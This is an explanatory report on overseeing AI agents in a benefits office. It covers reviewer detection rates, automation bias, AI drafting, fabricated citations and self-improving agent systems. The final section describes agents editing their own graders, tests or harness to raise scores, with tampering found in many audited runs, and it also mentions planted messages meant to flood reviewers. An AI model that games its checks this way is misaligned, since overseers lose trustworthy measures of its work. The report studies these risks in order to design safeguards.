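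### What reviewers miss

Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by planting some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

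The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. A supervisor reviewing a few proposals about her own office would surely do better than 13.6%.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the code passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement, for example by ignoring refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

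In 65 of the 71 failures, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but in only 35 did their targeted checks produce evidence that could have exposed the fault. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. A supervisor could likewise spend half an hour on the wording of the 21-day proposal without asking which other programs use the old deadline.

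The tasks were short. The detection rate ranged from 8% to 75% across faults, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In the benefits office, a proposal to cut the deadline from 14 days to four would probably stand out more than one to cut it to 12.

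The study closest to the benefits office is the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, in which a wrong chatbot suggestion roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy. The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly. An approver with the same habits would approve some harmful proposals and reject some that would have helped claimants.

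### Automation bias and its limits

Automation bias, which the AI Act warns about, can lead people to follow wrong advice from an automated system or to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in fields such as aviation. The second error matters for proposals because a supervisor may stop looking for faults after seeing that a proposal has passed every automatic check. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

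People sometimes reject what a machine produces, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls about possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault displayed a wrong one. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made, well below the rate for human reviewers' suggestions.

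Supervising an agent can protect people from manipulative web designs. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants fell for these designs less often when overseeing an agent than when working alone. But they noticed less of the page around the agent's chosen path. When asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, 66% of those overseeing an agent said no, against 59% of those working alone.

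The child-welfare staff probably had an advantage over the testers in Anthropic's study because they could compare the score with what they knew about the call. An approver in the benefits office needs something similar, such as the claimants' original messages and a replay that the agent did not run.

### Eight harmful proposals in 200

Suppose again that the agent files 200 proposals a month and eight are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful ones lets 3.2 through on average. That 60% is an assumption, and it is higher than the detection rates in the studies above. If she caught 39%, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did, 4.9 would get through.

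Suppose automatic checks run first and catch 75% of the harmful proposals. Two of the eight would reach the reviewer, and she would miss 40% of those, so an average of 0.8 would get through each month. Each harmful proposal has a 10% chance of passing both stages, so at least one would get through in about 57% of months.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches 60% of whatever the software misses. This would be true if proposals that fool the software were no more likely than others to fool her. Anthropic's experiment shows how the assumption can fail. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous ones that the automatic check let through. If the reviewer's 60% fell in about the same proportion, she would catch roughly a quarter of what the software missed.

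| Arrangement | Harmful proposals that take effect each month |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, catching 60% | 3.2 |
| Reviewer alone, catching 39% | 4.9 |
| Checks catching 75%, then a reviewer catching 60% of the rest | 0.8 |
| Checks catching 75%, then a reviewer catching 25% of the rest | 1.5 |

Reviewers and software may miss the same bad changes because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Software easily rejects a deadline of minus seven days, which a reviewer would also have caught, so the faults that remain are subtle ones. Both may also rely on the same faulty information, because a reviewer who reads only the software's report will not think of a rule that nobody has entered into the software.

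Reviewers also miss harmful proposals because so few proposals are harmful. Once the checks have removed six harmful proposals, only two of the remaining 194 are harmful, or about 1%. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed tests in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Sorting images is quite different from reading proposals, so the effect may not be the same size for proposals.

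Dependence can also help the office. If the software is good at finding conflicts between dates and the reviewer is good at noticing unfairness, each will tend to catch what the other misses, and fewer than 0.8 bad changes will get through. The office should therefore have its reviewer concentrate on questions the software cannot answer.

### The dispute over constant human involvement

Two US officials disagreed at a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 about how much human involvement agencies can sustain (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, but restrict their privileges and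 monitor them continuously.

The evidence supports Rojas where agents take many small steps. A person who has to approve every step soon does so out of habit, and there can be far more steps than any staff could review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at the leading AI developers reaches dedicated human safety review. But monitoring may catch a bad change only after it has done harm, for example after letters with a wrong deadline have gone out.

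Policy proposals are few enough for Phogat's approach. Reviewing 200 proposals a month at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, most of one person's working week. Rojas's restricted privileges suit the income limit, but a person still has to decide whether 21 days is a fair deadline.

### Fewer requests and clearer ones

Reviewers may judge requests better when they receive fewer of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that, in response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people, while Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives evidence that sending everything to a reviewer who gets tired can make a system less safe than sending only part of it.

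Whether this helps depends on what the office stops reviewing. Suppose it applied the 100 least risky-looking proposals automatically, and one of the eight harmful ones was among them. The reviewer would then see 100 proposals, seven of them harmful, and would have to catch at least 69% of the harmful ones, instead of 60%, for the office to be better off. Having the agent merge overlapping proposals and drop trivial ones is safer, because no change then takes effect unread. A cap on the number of proposals would also help against an attacker who plants messages to make the agent flood the reviewer.

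Plain summaries have a weaker record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw the agent's ordinary log for some answers, and for others the log plus a list of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. With the list, participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

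One likely reason is that the list put a green tick beside each requirement the agent classed as met, even when the agent was wrong. The benefits office should therefore take its summary of effects from the replay, not from the agent.

The order of reading may matter too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Similarly, Anthropic's automatic check does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The check performed worse in tests that included the explanations. The head of policy could read the changed words and the replay first, and the agent's reason last.

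### Planted errors

An office can test its reviewers by adding proposals it knows are bad. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity and counting those that neither software nor people find. This measures the two checks together, so the company doesn't have to assume that software and people miss flaws independently.

Planted errors may also help reviewers catch real ones. Epping and colleagues studied people who label medical images on a platform that gives them feedback on some images with known answers. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were. Any such effect may wear off quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after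 an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from only six people.

A small office will learn slowly from such tests. If it plants two bad proposals a month and its staff and software catch all 24 in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. The program that applies changes must refuse planted proposals even if someone approves them, or the test could put a bad change into effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. The office should tell staff about the tests and respond to a missed error with a break or more training.

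### A second approver and time to read

If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of harmful proposals and either can refuse a proposal, 16% of the harmful ones get past both, or 1.3 of the eight. But reviewers with the same training and the same papers will tend to miss the same things. In the cell-sorting tests, a majority vote of seven people did worse than one person when only 10% of the images were cancerous, because most people were wrong about most of the cancerous cells. Requiring both reviewers to approve avoids that problem, but each may check less carefully because the other will also look.

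It helps to give two approvers different jobs. For a serious proposal, such as cutting the deadline to seven days, a lawyer could check the change against the legislation while an experienced caseworker considers who would miss the deadline. A second approver also blocks more good proposals. If each wrongly refuses 10% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will refuse 19%. The office should therefore require two approvers only for changes that could make people lose their payments.

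Both approvers need time to review each change. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the fault, so the difference does not prove that slower reading finds more faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum number of approvals per hour and tracking how long reviewers spend on each request. A minimum reading time would not be enough on its own, because reviewers could easily meet it by leaving the page open.

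Limits on speed create queues, and AWS advises organisations to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer is unavailable. A request can pass to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For the document deadline, the safe default is the rule already in force, so an unread proposal should lapse or wait, and claimants keep their 14 days.

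## Drafts an AI system may write freely

The benefits office doesn't need a person to approve each version of a draft before the agent writes it, because a draft changes nothing until someone uses it. This is safe only while the text is still a draft, and having "draft" in the file name doesn't guarantee that.

### What makes a text a draft

Suppose the office has no policy on home visits and the director asks the agent to write one. The text is a draft if the office stores it apart from the rules in force, the text itself is marked as a draft, no other system reads it as a rule, and it takes effect only when a named person, here the director, adopts it.

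Storing drafts separately is simple, because the agent can already write to one folder and only read the one that holds adopted policies. Every page also has to be marked as a draft, because if a caseworker copies a page into an email, the email won't show which folder it came from.

An office can easily fail to notice that another system is treating its drafts as rules. The agent answers claimants' questions by searching the office's documents. If the search includes the drafts folder, the agent may tell a claimant that staff can visit her home at a day's notice, although no such policy exists. For these answers, the agent should search only adopted texts. Staff can test this by putting an invented rule, such as a payment for bicycle repairs, in the drafts folder and asking the agent about it.

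### Why the agent needs no permission to draft

Mistakes in a draft are easy to fix before it is adopted. If the agent's draft allows visits at six in the morning, the director can delete that line before it affects any claimant. Asking permission before each rewrite would only add to the requests that people approve out of habit.

The other reason is that the agent can write several versions, such as a brief explanation of a refusal for the claimant and a longer one for her adviser. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, advises officials to consider asking a model the same question more than once, because differences between the answers reveal uncertainty. If four summaries of the regulation on irregular earnings give an averaging period of three months and a fifth gives twelve, the caseworker knows to check the period in the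 regulation. Five matching answers are more reassuring, but they could all repeat an error from the same outdated leaflet.

Some agencies already treat drafting as a routine use of AI. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists first drafts of documents and briefings among the agency's uses of Microsoft's Copilot.

### How a first draft shapes the final text

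A mistake in a draft does little harm only if someone finds it before the policy is adopted, and a draft that looks finished can make that less likely. People tend to stay close to the first version or number they see, which is called anchoring. If the agent's draft allows home visits at 24 hours' notice, staff may argue for 48 hours without asking whether the office should make home visits at all. The final policy could then keep the agent's main choice even if staff rewrote every sentence.

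Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, who warns that people who "skip the writing" easily skip the thinking too. He presents this as a risk but doesn't measure it. The experiment in which caseworkers adopted a chatbot's wrong answers makes the risk plausible, though picking an answer from a list is a different task from editing a draft.

The director can record her own view first, as reviewers of proposals can, and then ask for two drafts that differ in substance, one allowing visits only at the claimant's request and one allowing them at short notice. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts too, because models tend to go along with what a user seems to want. For example, a request for "a policy that lets us check on suspicious claimants" already assumes that some claimants are suspicious and that the office should check on them.

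### More text than people can read

AI has made text much quicker to write but no quicker to read carefully. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that a request to companies for information or proposals used to bring in about 10 responses and now brings in 500 (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). If each response took 20 minutes to read, the total would grow from a little over three hours to about 167, or about four weeks of one person's work.

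The US tax authority, the IRS, has a similar problem with public comments on its proposed regulations. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI. IRS software finds duplicate comments, but AI words the same point differently for each person, and officials told GAO they had no way to identify such comments. They also said they had enough staff at the time and the comments did not substantially delay the regulation. GAO recommended a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed because it considers its existing guidelines deliberately flexible.

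In those cases the text came from outside, but an agent can also give its own office more text than it can read. If it wrote ten versions of each of 40 letters a day, a caseworker who spent two minutes on each version would need more than 13 hours to read them all. The agent should offer one version and write others on request.

Ascher argues that agencies should not use language models for more work than their staff can review. He would also avoid them where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court ruling, but confirming a model's conclusion that the rule fits every relevant ruling is much harder. Similarly, the agent's summary of 180 claimants' messages saves little time if someone has to read all 180 to trust it.

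### Drafts that come into use without adoption

Suppose a caseworker prints the home visits draft for a meeting. A colleague who missed the meeting finds the pages on a desk and starts arranging visits. Claimants are now subject to a policy the director never adopted.

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers which AI texts US agencies must keep as records. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulates are generally not records. AI text may become a record when an agency relies on it in a decision, shares it with others or puts it into an agency system. These events are also useful warning signs that a draft can start to affect people. The benefits office can't ban sharing, because colleagues have to comment on drafts, but it can forbid staff to decide a claim based on an unadopted text and set the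 claims software to reject any reason that doesn't cite an adopted rule.

Formally adopting a draft without really reviewing it is no better. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE then adopted the chatbot's answers wholesale as its grounds for ending more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026, a court held the terminations unconstitutional. It rejected the government's argument that the exchange had merely provided context, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Similarly, a caseworker who sends a letter containing a bad reason could not expect to blame the agent that drafted it.

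### What governments let AI write, and who decides

New Zealand's guidance for regulators limits AI mainly to drafting and similar support work. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026) considers language models well suited to summaries and letters, and leaves decisions about people's rights to legally authorised officials. In one of its examples, an AI assistant at the Department of Conservation finds and cites relevant passages in long statutory documents for staff who handle applications to use public land. In another, Hutt City Council uses AI to summarise submissions and correspondence.

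The ministry says a human reviewer is necessary but "not sufficient", because of automation bias. It wants agencies to regularly examine how their reviewers work, as well as what the AI produces. New Zealanders can ask how an agency reached a decision about them, so the agency has to document the AI's part and be able to explain it.

The US Department of Transportation has planned to go much further by using Gemini to draft rules, according to a January 2026 ProPublica report based on department records and interviews with six employees. According to meeting notes, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," he said. One employee reported that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished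 at the time of the report.

At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people would be reading more drafts. In July 2026 its deputy secretary described a more modest use, saying that AI speeds up rulemaking by helping staff digest tens of thousands of comments (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*).

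The US writes its tax regulations in a more traditional way. GAO describes teams of Treasury and IRS officials who write them, and found no IRS system that used AI to analyse the comments. But according to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents, so this may change.

| Body | What AI writes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Department of Conservation | Answers to staff questions, with citations | Officials with delegated authority |
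| Hutt City Council | Summaries of submissions and correspondence | Authorised officers |
| US Department of Transportation | Drafts of proposed rules, under the plan ProPublica reported | Department officials, after staff have edited the draft |
| US Treasury and IRS | No part of the regulations in the process GAO describes | Treasury and IRS officials |

### A paid report with an invented quotation

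In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. DEWR published Deloitte's report in July 2025. According to SightsIn Plus, Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* attributes the errors to the use of AI.

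The misquoted case was *Amato v Commonwealth*, a challenge to a Robodebt demand. Deloitte's report quoted the judge, with her name misspelled, as saying that the decision-maker must have evidence that a debt is owed. In August 2025 DEWR forwarded to Deloitte an enquiry from a journalist who had pointed out that no such passage appears in the court's orders. The invented sentence was sensible and fitted what readers knew about Robodebt, so its wording would not have made a reviewer suspicious. Anyone who opened the orders could have found the error in minutes, but neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's caught it before publication.

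Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release on a Senate hearing. DEWR put a corrected report online in October. Another corrected version replaced it in February 2026, according to the page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). When a report contains false references, readers can't tell which of its findings have real support, though a false reference doesn't prove that the finding beside it is wrong.

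South Africa's government made a similar mistake with a draft national AI policy, which its Cabinet approved before publication on 10 April 2026 (Nozulela, 2026). The reference list contained fictitious sources. The minister responsible withdrew the draft later that month, and in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) he gives unverified AI citations as the most plausible explanation. The review had failed and the episode was embarrassing, but the damage was limited because the policy was still a draft that nobody had to follow.

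Software can find only some of these errors, though it can easily detect dead links. In four reports by the consulting firm PwC's Middle East business, some footnotes linked to pages that did not exist and others linked to real pages that did not contain the evidence, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). If the home visits draft cites a section of the Income Support Act, someone has to read that section to check that it supports the draft before the director adopts the policy.

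### A refusal letter, sentence by sentence

The woman who earned $1,880 in December 2026 was $30 over the limit, so the office refuses her claim. Her letter could read as follows.

| Sentence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| We have refused your claim for December 2026. | Fixed | This is the decision, and the rule engine's result selects the sentence |
| Your income that month was $1,880, and the limit was $1,850. | Fixed, with numbers filled in by software | An error could lead her to accept a wrong decision |
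| You told us that you worked extra shifts before the holidays. | Free | It repeats what she wrote, and the caseworker can compare it with her message |
| Pay for extra shifts counts as income. | Fixed, chosen from approved explanations | It states a rule |
| The limit rises to $1,900 on 1 January, so you may qualify if you apply again. | Fixed, included only if the engine confirms it | She may plan her next month around it |
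| You have 30 days to appeal against this decision. | Fixed | The law sets the period |
| Please call us if you would like to go through this letter with someone. | Free | It affects the tone but not her rights |

The agent may write a sentence freely if an error in it could not make the claimant lose money or a right. Only two of the seven sentences meet this test, which is typical of letters that announce a decision. The agent can write much more freely in a summary for a colleague or a reply to a general question.

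Sentences the agent writes freely can still undermine the fixed ones. Suppose the agent adds that the figures are clear and an appeal is unlikely to succeed. This changes no number and leaves the appeal notice intact, but it could persuade the reader not to appeal. The office can tell the agent never to predict the result of an appeal, but the caseworker still has to check for such remarks. Reviewers miss many errors, so the screen should highlight the free sentences to let the caseworker concentrate on two lines instead of seven.

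The caseworker adopts the letter by sending it under her own name. The office should keep the version she sent, the agent's draft and the prompt, so that it can later explain how the letter was written. If the claimant needs the letter in another language, the agent can translate the free sentences, but the fixed ones need a translation the office has already approved.

Fixed wording may also be hard to understand, especially if a lawyer wrote it decades ago. If claimants keep phoning to ask what the appeal notice means, the agent can write a clearer one. The new wording would appear in every refusal letter, so the agent has to send it to the head of policy as a proposal.

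## Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Like the wording of the appeal notice, the agent's instructions affect every letter it drafts, but some developers let an agent edit its instructions without approval. If caseworkers kept deleting the same stiff opening sentence from its drafts, such an agent could add a line asking for friendlier openings, and the next drafts would need less editing.

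The office then needs a way to tell whether an edit helped. It could take 200 old claims, have an experienced caseworker list what a good letter for each must contain, and keep new instructions only if they produce letters that score higher against those lists. But if the agent can also edit the scoring program or the lists, it can get any change accepted. For example, it could delete a requirement its letters keep failing, which would raise the score without improving the letters.

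Eisenach and colleagues discuss this problem in L3M, Amazon's system for running agents. L3M's code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, and agents can propose improvements to it. If a change breaks a proven guarantee, the computer cannot turn the code into a working program, but it can if the change weakens the guarantee itself. Someone other than the agent making the improvements therefore has to control both the specification and the test. Such tampering seems to be common. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a model to check published runs of five systems, and the model flagged tampering in 18% to 85% of the rounds of changes, depending on the system.

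### Exo's protected layer

*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its harness during a job. Most systems of this kind improve a harness beforehand by trying many versions on test tasks. Exo's agent changes its prompts and tools with the same file-editing tools it uses for its work, and it can also rewrite its procedure for deciding what to improve.

A faulty edit can disable the agent along with the code it would need to repair itself, and an edit can erase the record of what the agent has already tried. Exo therefore has two layers. The editable layer, the executor, contains the prompts, the tools and the code that selects what the model sees. The protected layer contains the history, the passwords, earlier versions of stored files, and the guardian, a program that decides whether a new executor may start.

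The history is append-only. If H(t) is the history after step t, then:

**H(t) is always the opening part of H(t + 1)**

New events go at the end of the record, and the agent can't alter or remove earlier ones. If it breaks one of its tools, the record will still show how.

To change its harness, the agent edits a copy of the executor's code and asks the guardian to replace the running version. Let π be the running executor, π′ the new one, s the current state of the system, and G the guardian's verdict, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The replacement rule is:

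**the next executor is π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and π otherwise**

The agent can write any π′, because the new code has no effect until the guardian starts it. After a replacement, the agent continues the same job with its history intact. If the new version turns out badly, Exo can go back to an earlier one, though this can't undo effects outside the system, such as a letter already sent.

Krentsel and colleagues prove that the history survives any number of self-edits, as long as every change to the protected data goes through the protected layer. Exo's development configuration doesn't meet this condition because it leaves too much open to editing. An office that tried Exo in that configuration and then used it for real work without changing the configuration would not have the protection.

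### What Exo saves and what its guardian misses

The researchers had Exo and two other coding agents, Codex and Pi, play an online role-playing game that requires hours of repetitive work. Each agent also repeated two of the tasks with a new game account, keeping what it had learned.

| Game task | Exo | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all combat skills | $3.71 | $7.26 | $7.95 |
| The same, second time | $1.92 | $6.87 | $10.89 |
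| Craft a difficult item | $2.99 | $3.90 | $3.41 |
| The same, second time | $0.88 | $1.89 | $1.61 |
| Complete quests, cost per point | $0.28 | $0.24 | $0.21 |

All three agents finished the combat and crafting tasks. Exo's model costs were 12% to 53% lower the first time and 45% to 82% lower the second. Exo cost more on the quests because each quest is different, so a tool built for one is of little use in the next. The combat and crafting figures come from single runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

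Another test, closer to office work, used requests involving everyday apps, such as working out how much someone had paid their roommates. Exo and an otherwise identical agent that could not edit itself both passed 96.9% of the final tasks, but Exo's cost per task was 61% lower. The saving was 43% when the cost of learning was included. A much weaker model, GPT-5-mini, gained almost nothing from being able to edit itself.

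By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds. Code can build and still be wrong, as the faulty salary tax formula in OpenFisca's example would. Suppose the benefits office's agent rewrote its harness to quote the income limit from memory, to save a search for each question. The new version would build and cost less to run, but in January the agent would tell claimants that the limit was still $1,850. Staff could see in the history when the change happened and restore the old version. But the guardian would not have prevented the wrong answers, because its default check protects the agent's ability to recover and does not assess its conduct.

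Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that the guardian guarantees only what it checks. They suggest stronger versions that would test new code in a copy of the environment, have a model inspect it, or ask a person to approve it. The agent could propose extra tests, but changes to the acceptance criteria would need separate authorisation. A stronger guardian would still govern only changes to the harness, so the database would also need to enforce the income limit.

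### Tax AI and the graders Codex can edit

Tax AI is a working product that improves in a similar way. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built it for a network of more than 30 US accounting firms. An accountant uploads a client's documents, Tax AI prepares the tax return, and the accountant corrects and files it.

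Suppose Tax AI keeps leaving out the number of days a client rented out a property at a fair price, and accountants keep filling it in. Software compares Tax AI's answers with the filed returns and groups similar corrections. Once a review confirms that the pattern is a real fault, it becomes a task for Codex.

Codex works on a separate copy of the product's code. It can edit the part that reads rental documents, the tests, and the graders, which decide whether an answer counts as correct. It can read but not change the production evidence, which includes the client's documents, the record of what Tax AI did, Tax AI's original answers, and the return the accountant filed. Codex looks for the cause, changes the code, and runs a test for the missing field and a wider set of tests for other faults. It then submits the change to engineers, who review it and decide whether to release it. If the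 evidence is unclear, the case goes back to the product team.

By the companies' own figures, Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in a pilot during the 2026 tax season. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and within six weeks 86% did. The returns became harder during the season, which makes the gain more impressive. But the pilot had no comparison with ordinary engineering, and the work on rental properties alone took about six weeks and a lot of engineers' attention. Tax AI's accuracy is measured against the filed return, so any mistake an accountant overlooks probably counts as correct.

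Srinivasan and colleagues write that Codex may "refine the grader" if the grader counts harmless differences as failures. This is sometimes the right fix. For example, an accountant may carry over a figure from last year's return that isn't in the new documents, and Tax AI shouldn't lose marks for missing it. But if a similar edit stopped the grader from counting blank rental days as errors, the score would rise while accountants still had to fill in the field by hand. Codex could make that edit without intending to deceive anyone, because an overly strict grader and a faulty product both produce failed tests.

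The wider tests are in the same editable copy, so the main safeguard is the engineers' review. A reviewer who sees that every test has passed may not notice that one has become easier. The read-only evidence helps because anyone can rerun the original grader on the original documents. An office with a similar system could run both versions of the code through both versions of the grader before the review. In this invented example, the new code with the new grader scores 77%, up from 60%.

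| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 60% | 75% |
| New code | 62% | 77% |

The new code adds only two points, and the rest of the rise comes from the grader. The reviewer can then judge the two changes separately and approve the new grader only if the answers it now accepts are correct.

### ETA, Parthenon Law and SkillOpt

Researchers have tried stricter limits than Tax AI's. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, built an agent that controls a robot arm, mostly in simulation. The model chooses one action at a time, and software checks the action before the robot moves. The model can't rewrite its tools, the robot's controllers or the safety rules. It can propose new written guidance, for example on how to recover after dropping an object, but the guidance cannot move the robot by itself. A proposed update u takes effect only if it passes four tests:

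**Promote(u) = D(u) and Q(u) and R(u) and H(u)**

D is an automatic check that the update breaks none of the fixed rules. Q is a review of the update in a separate session from the one that wrote it. R requires the robot to succeed, using the update, on the task that inspired the update. H compares the robot's results with and without the update on held-out tasks, and requires better results and no new safety problems.

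No update passed all four tests. With one kind of update, a set of instructions drawn from a successful run, the agent succeeded in one of 30 attempts, compared with four without it. In another experiment, the agent revised its guidance over three rounds of ten tasks and succeeded on none, then one, then none. Someone who had stopped after the second round might have kept a useless change. The experiments show that the tests can keep out bad updates, but not whether they would let a good one through, since none came up.

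*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that reads the documents in a legal matter and writes a memo or contract. One model session writes the document, and another scores it against a hidden list of criteria. A third, the learner, receives an account of the failures with the criteria and case facts removed, and edits the agent's checklists, tools and legal reference data. The underlying model, the program it runs in and the hidden criteria stay fixed.

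The software keeps an edit only if it is general enough to apply to other matters, any new code compiles and passes safety checks, and the share of criteria met increases. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and logs the failure. On 1,251 test matters, GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the criteria without the added material and 89.9% with it, but still met every criterion in only 11% of matters.

The legal reference data include statutes and 66 sets of deadline rules, so the learner could change a legal deadline if the change raised the score. The test would expose a wrong deadline only if one of the legal matters in the test depended on it. These permissions are too loose for the benefits office, where the appeal period is read-only.

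A rising score can also be partly luck. On the ten hardest matters, scores varied by several points from version to version, and the software kept only the best version so far. One model's score rose from 45.3% to 55.8% this way. When scores are noisy, the best score so far tends to rise even if none of the edits helps, so some of the gain might disappear on new matters.

In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one model edits a single document of instructions for another. The second model attempts a batch of tasks, then the first reads the results and proposes additions, deletions or replacements, by default no more than four. The software keeps the edits only if they raise the second model's score on a separate set of tasks.

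These quick edits cannot change one section of the document. Only a slower process can, after each full pass through the training tasks. It runs the same 20 tasks with the document from one pass earlier and with the current one, and the editing model writes lasting advice about what got better or worse. This advice must also pass the score test. With the full method, GPT-5.5's score on a set of spreadsheet tasks rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. The final documents contained between one and four accepted edits.

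In a separate comparison, removing both the slow process and the notes that guide the editing model lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%. Removing only the notes lowered it by less than two points, so the slow process seems to matter a lot for spreadsheets. On two other sets of tasks, removing both lowered the score by less than two points. The closed section guards against hasty edits but does not separate duties, because the same model writes both kinds of edit. In the benefits office, the agent could revise its advice on friendly openings every week, but the instruction never to predict the result of an appeal would change only with the head of policy's approval.

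| System | What it cannot change | What it can change | Test for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exo | History, passwords, guardian | The rest of the harness | By default, the code builds |
| Tax AI | Clients' documents, records of runs, filed returns | Product code, tests and graders | Tests, then engineers' review |
| ETA | Tools, controllers, safety rules | Written guidance | Rule check, separate review, repeat of the original task, and a gain on other tasks |
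| Parthenon Law | Model, the program it runs in, hidden criteria | Checklists, tools, legal reference data | General use, safe code, and a strictly higher score |
| SkillOpt | Model, harness, scoring, test tasks | One document, with one section reserved for the slow process | A strictly higher score on separate tasks |

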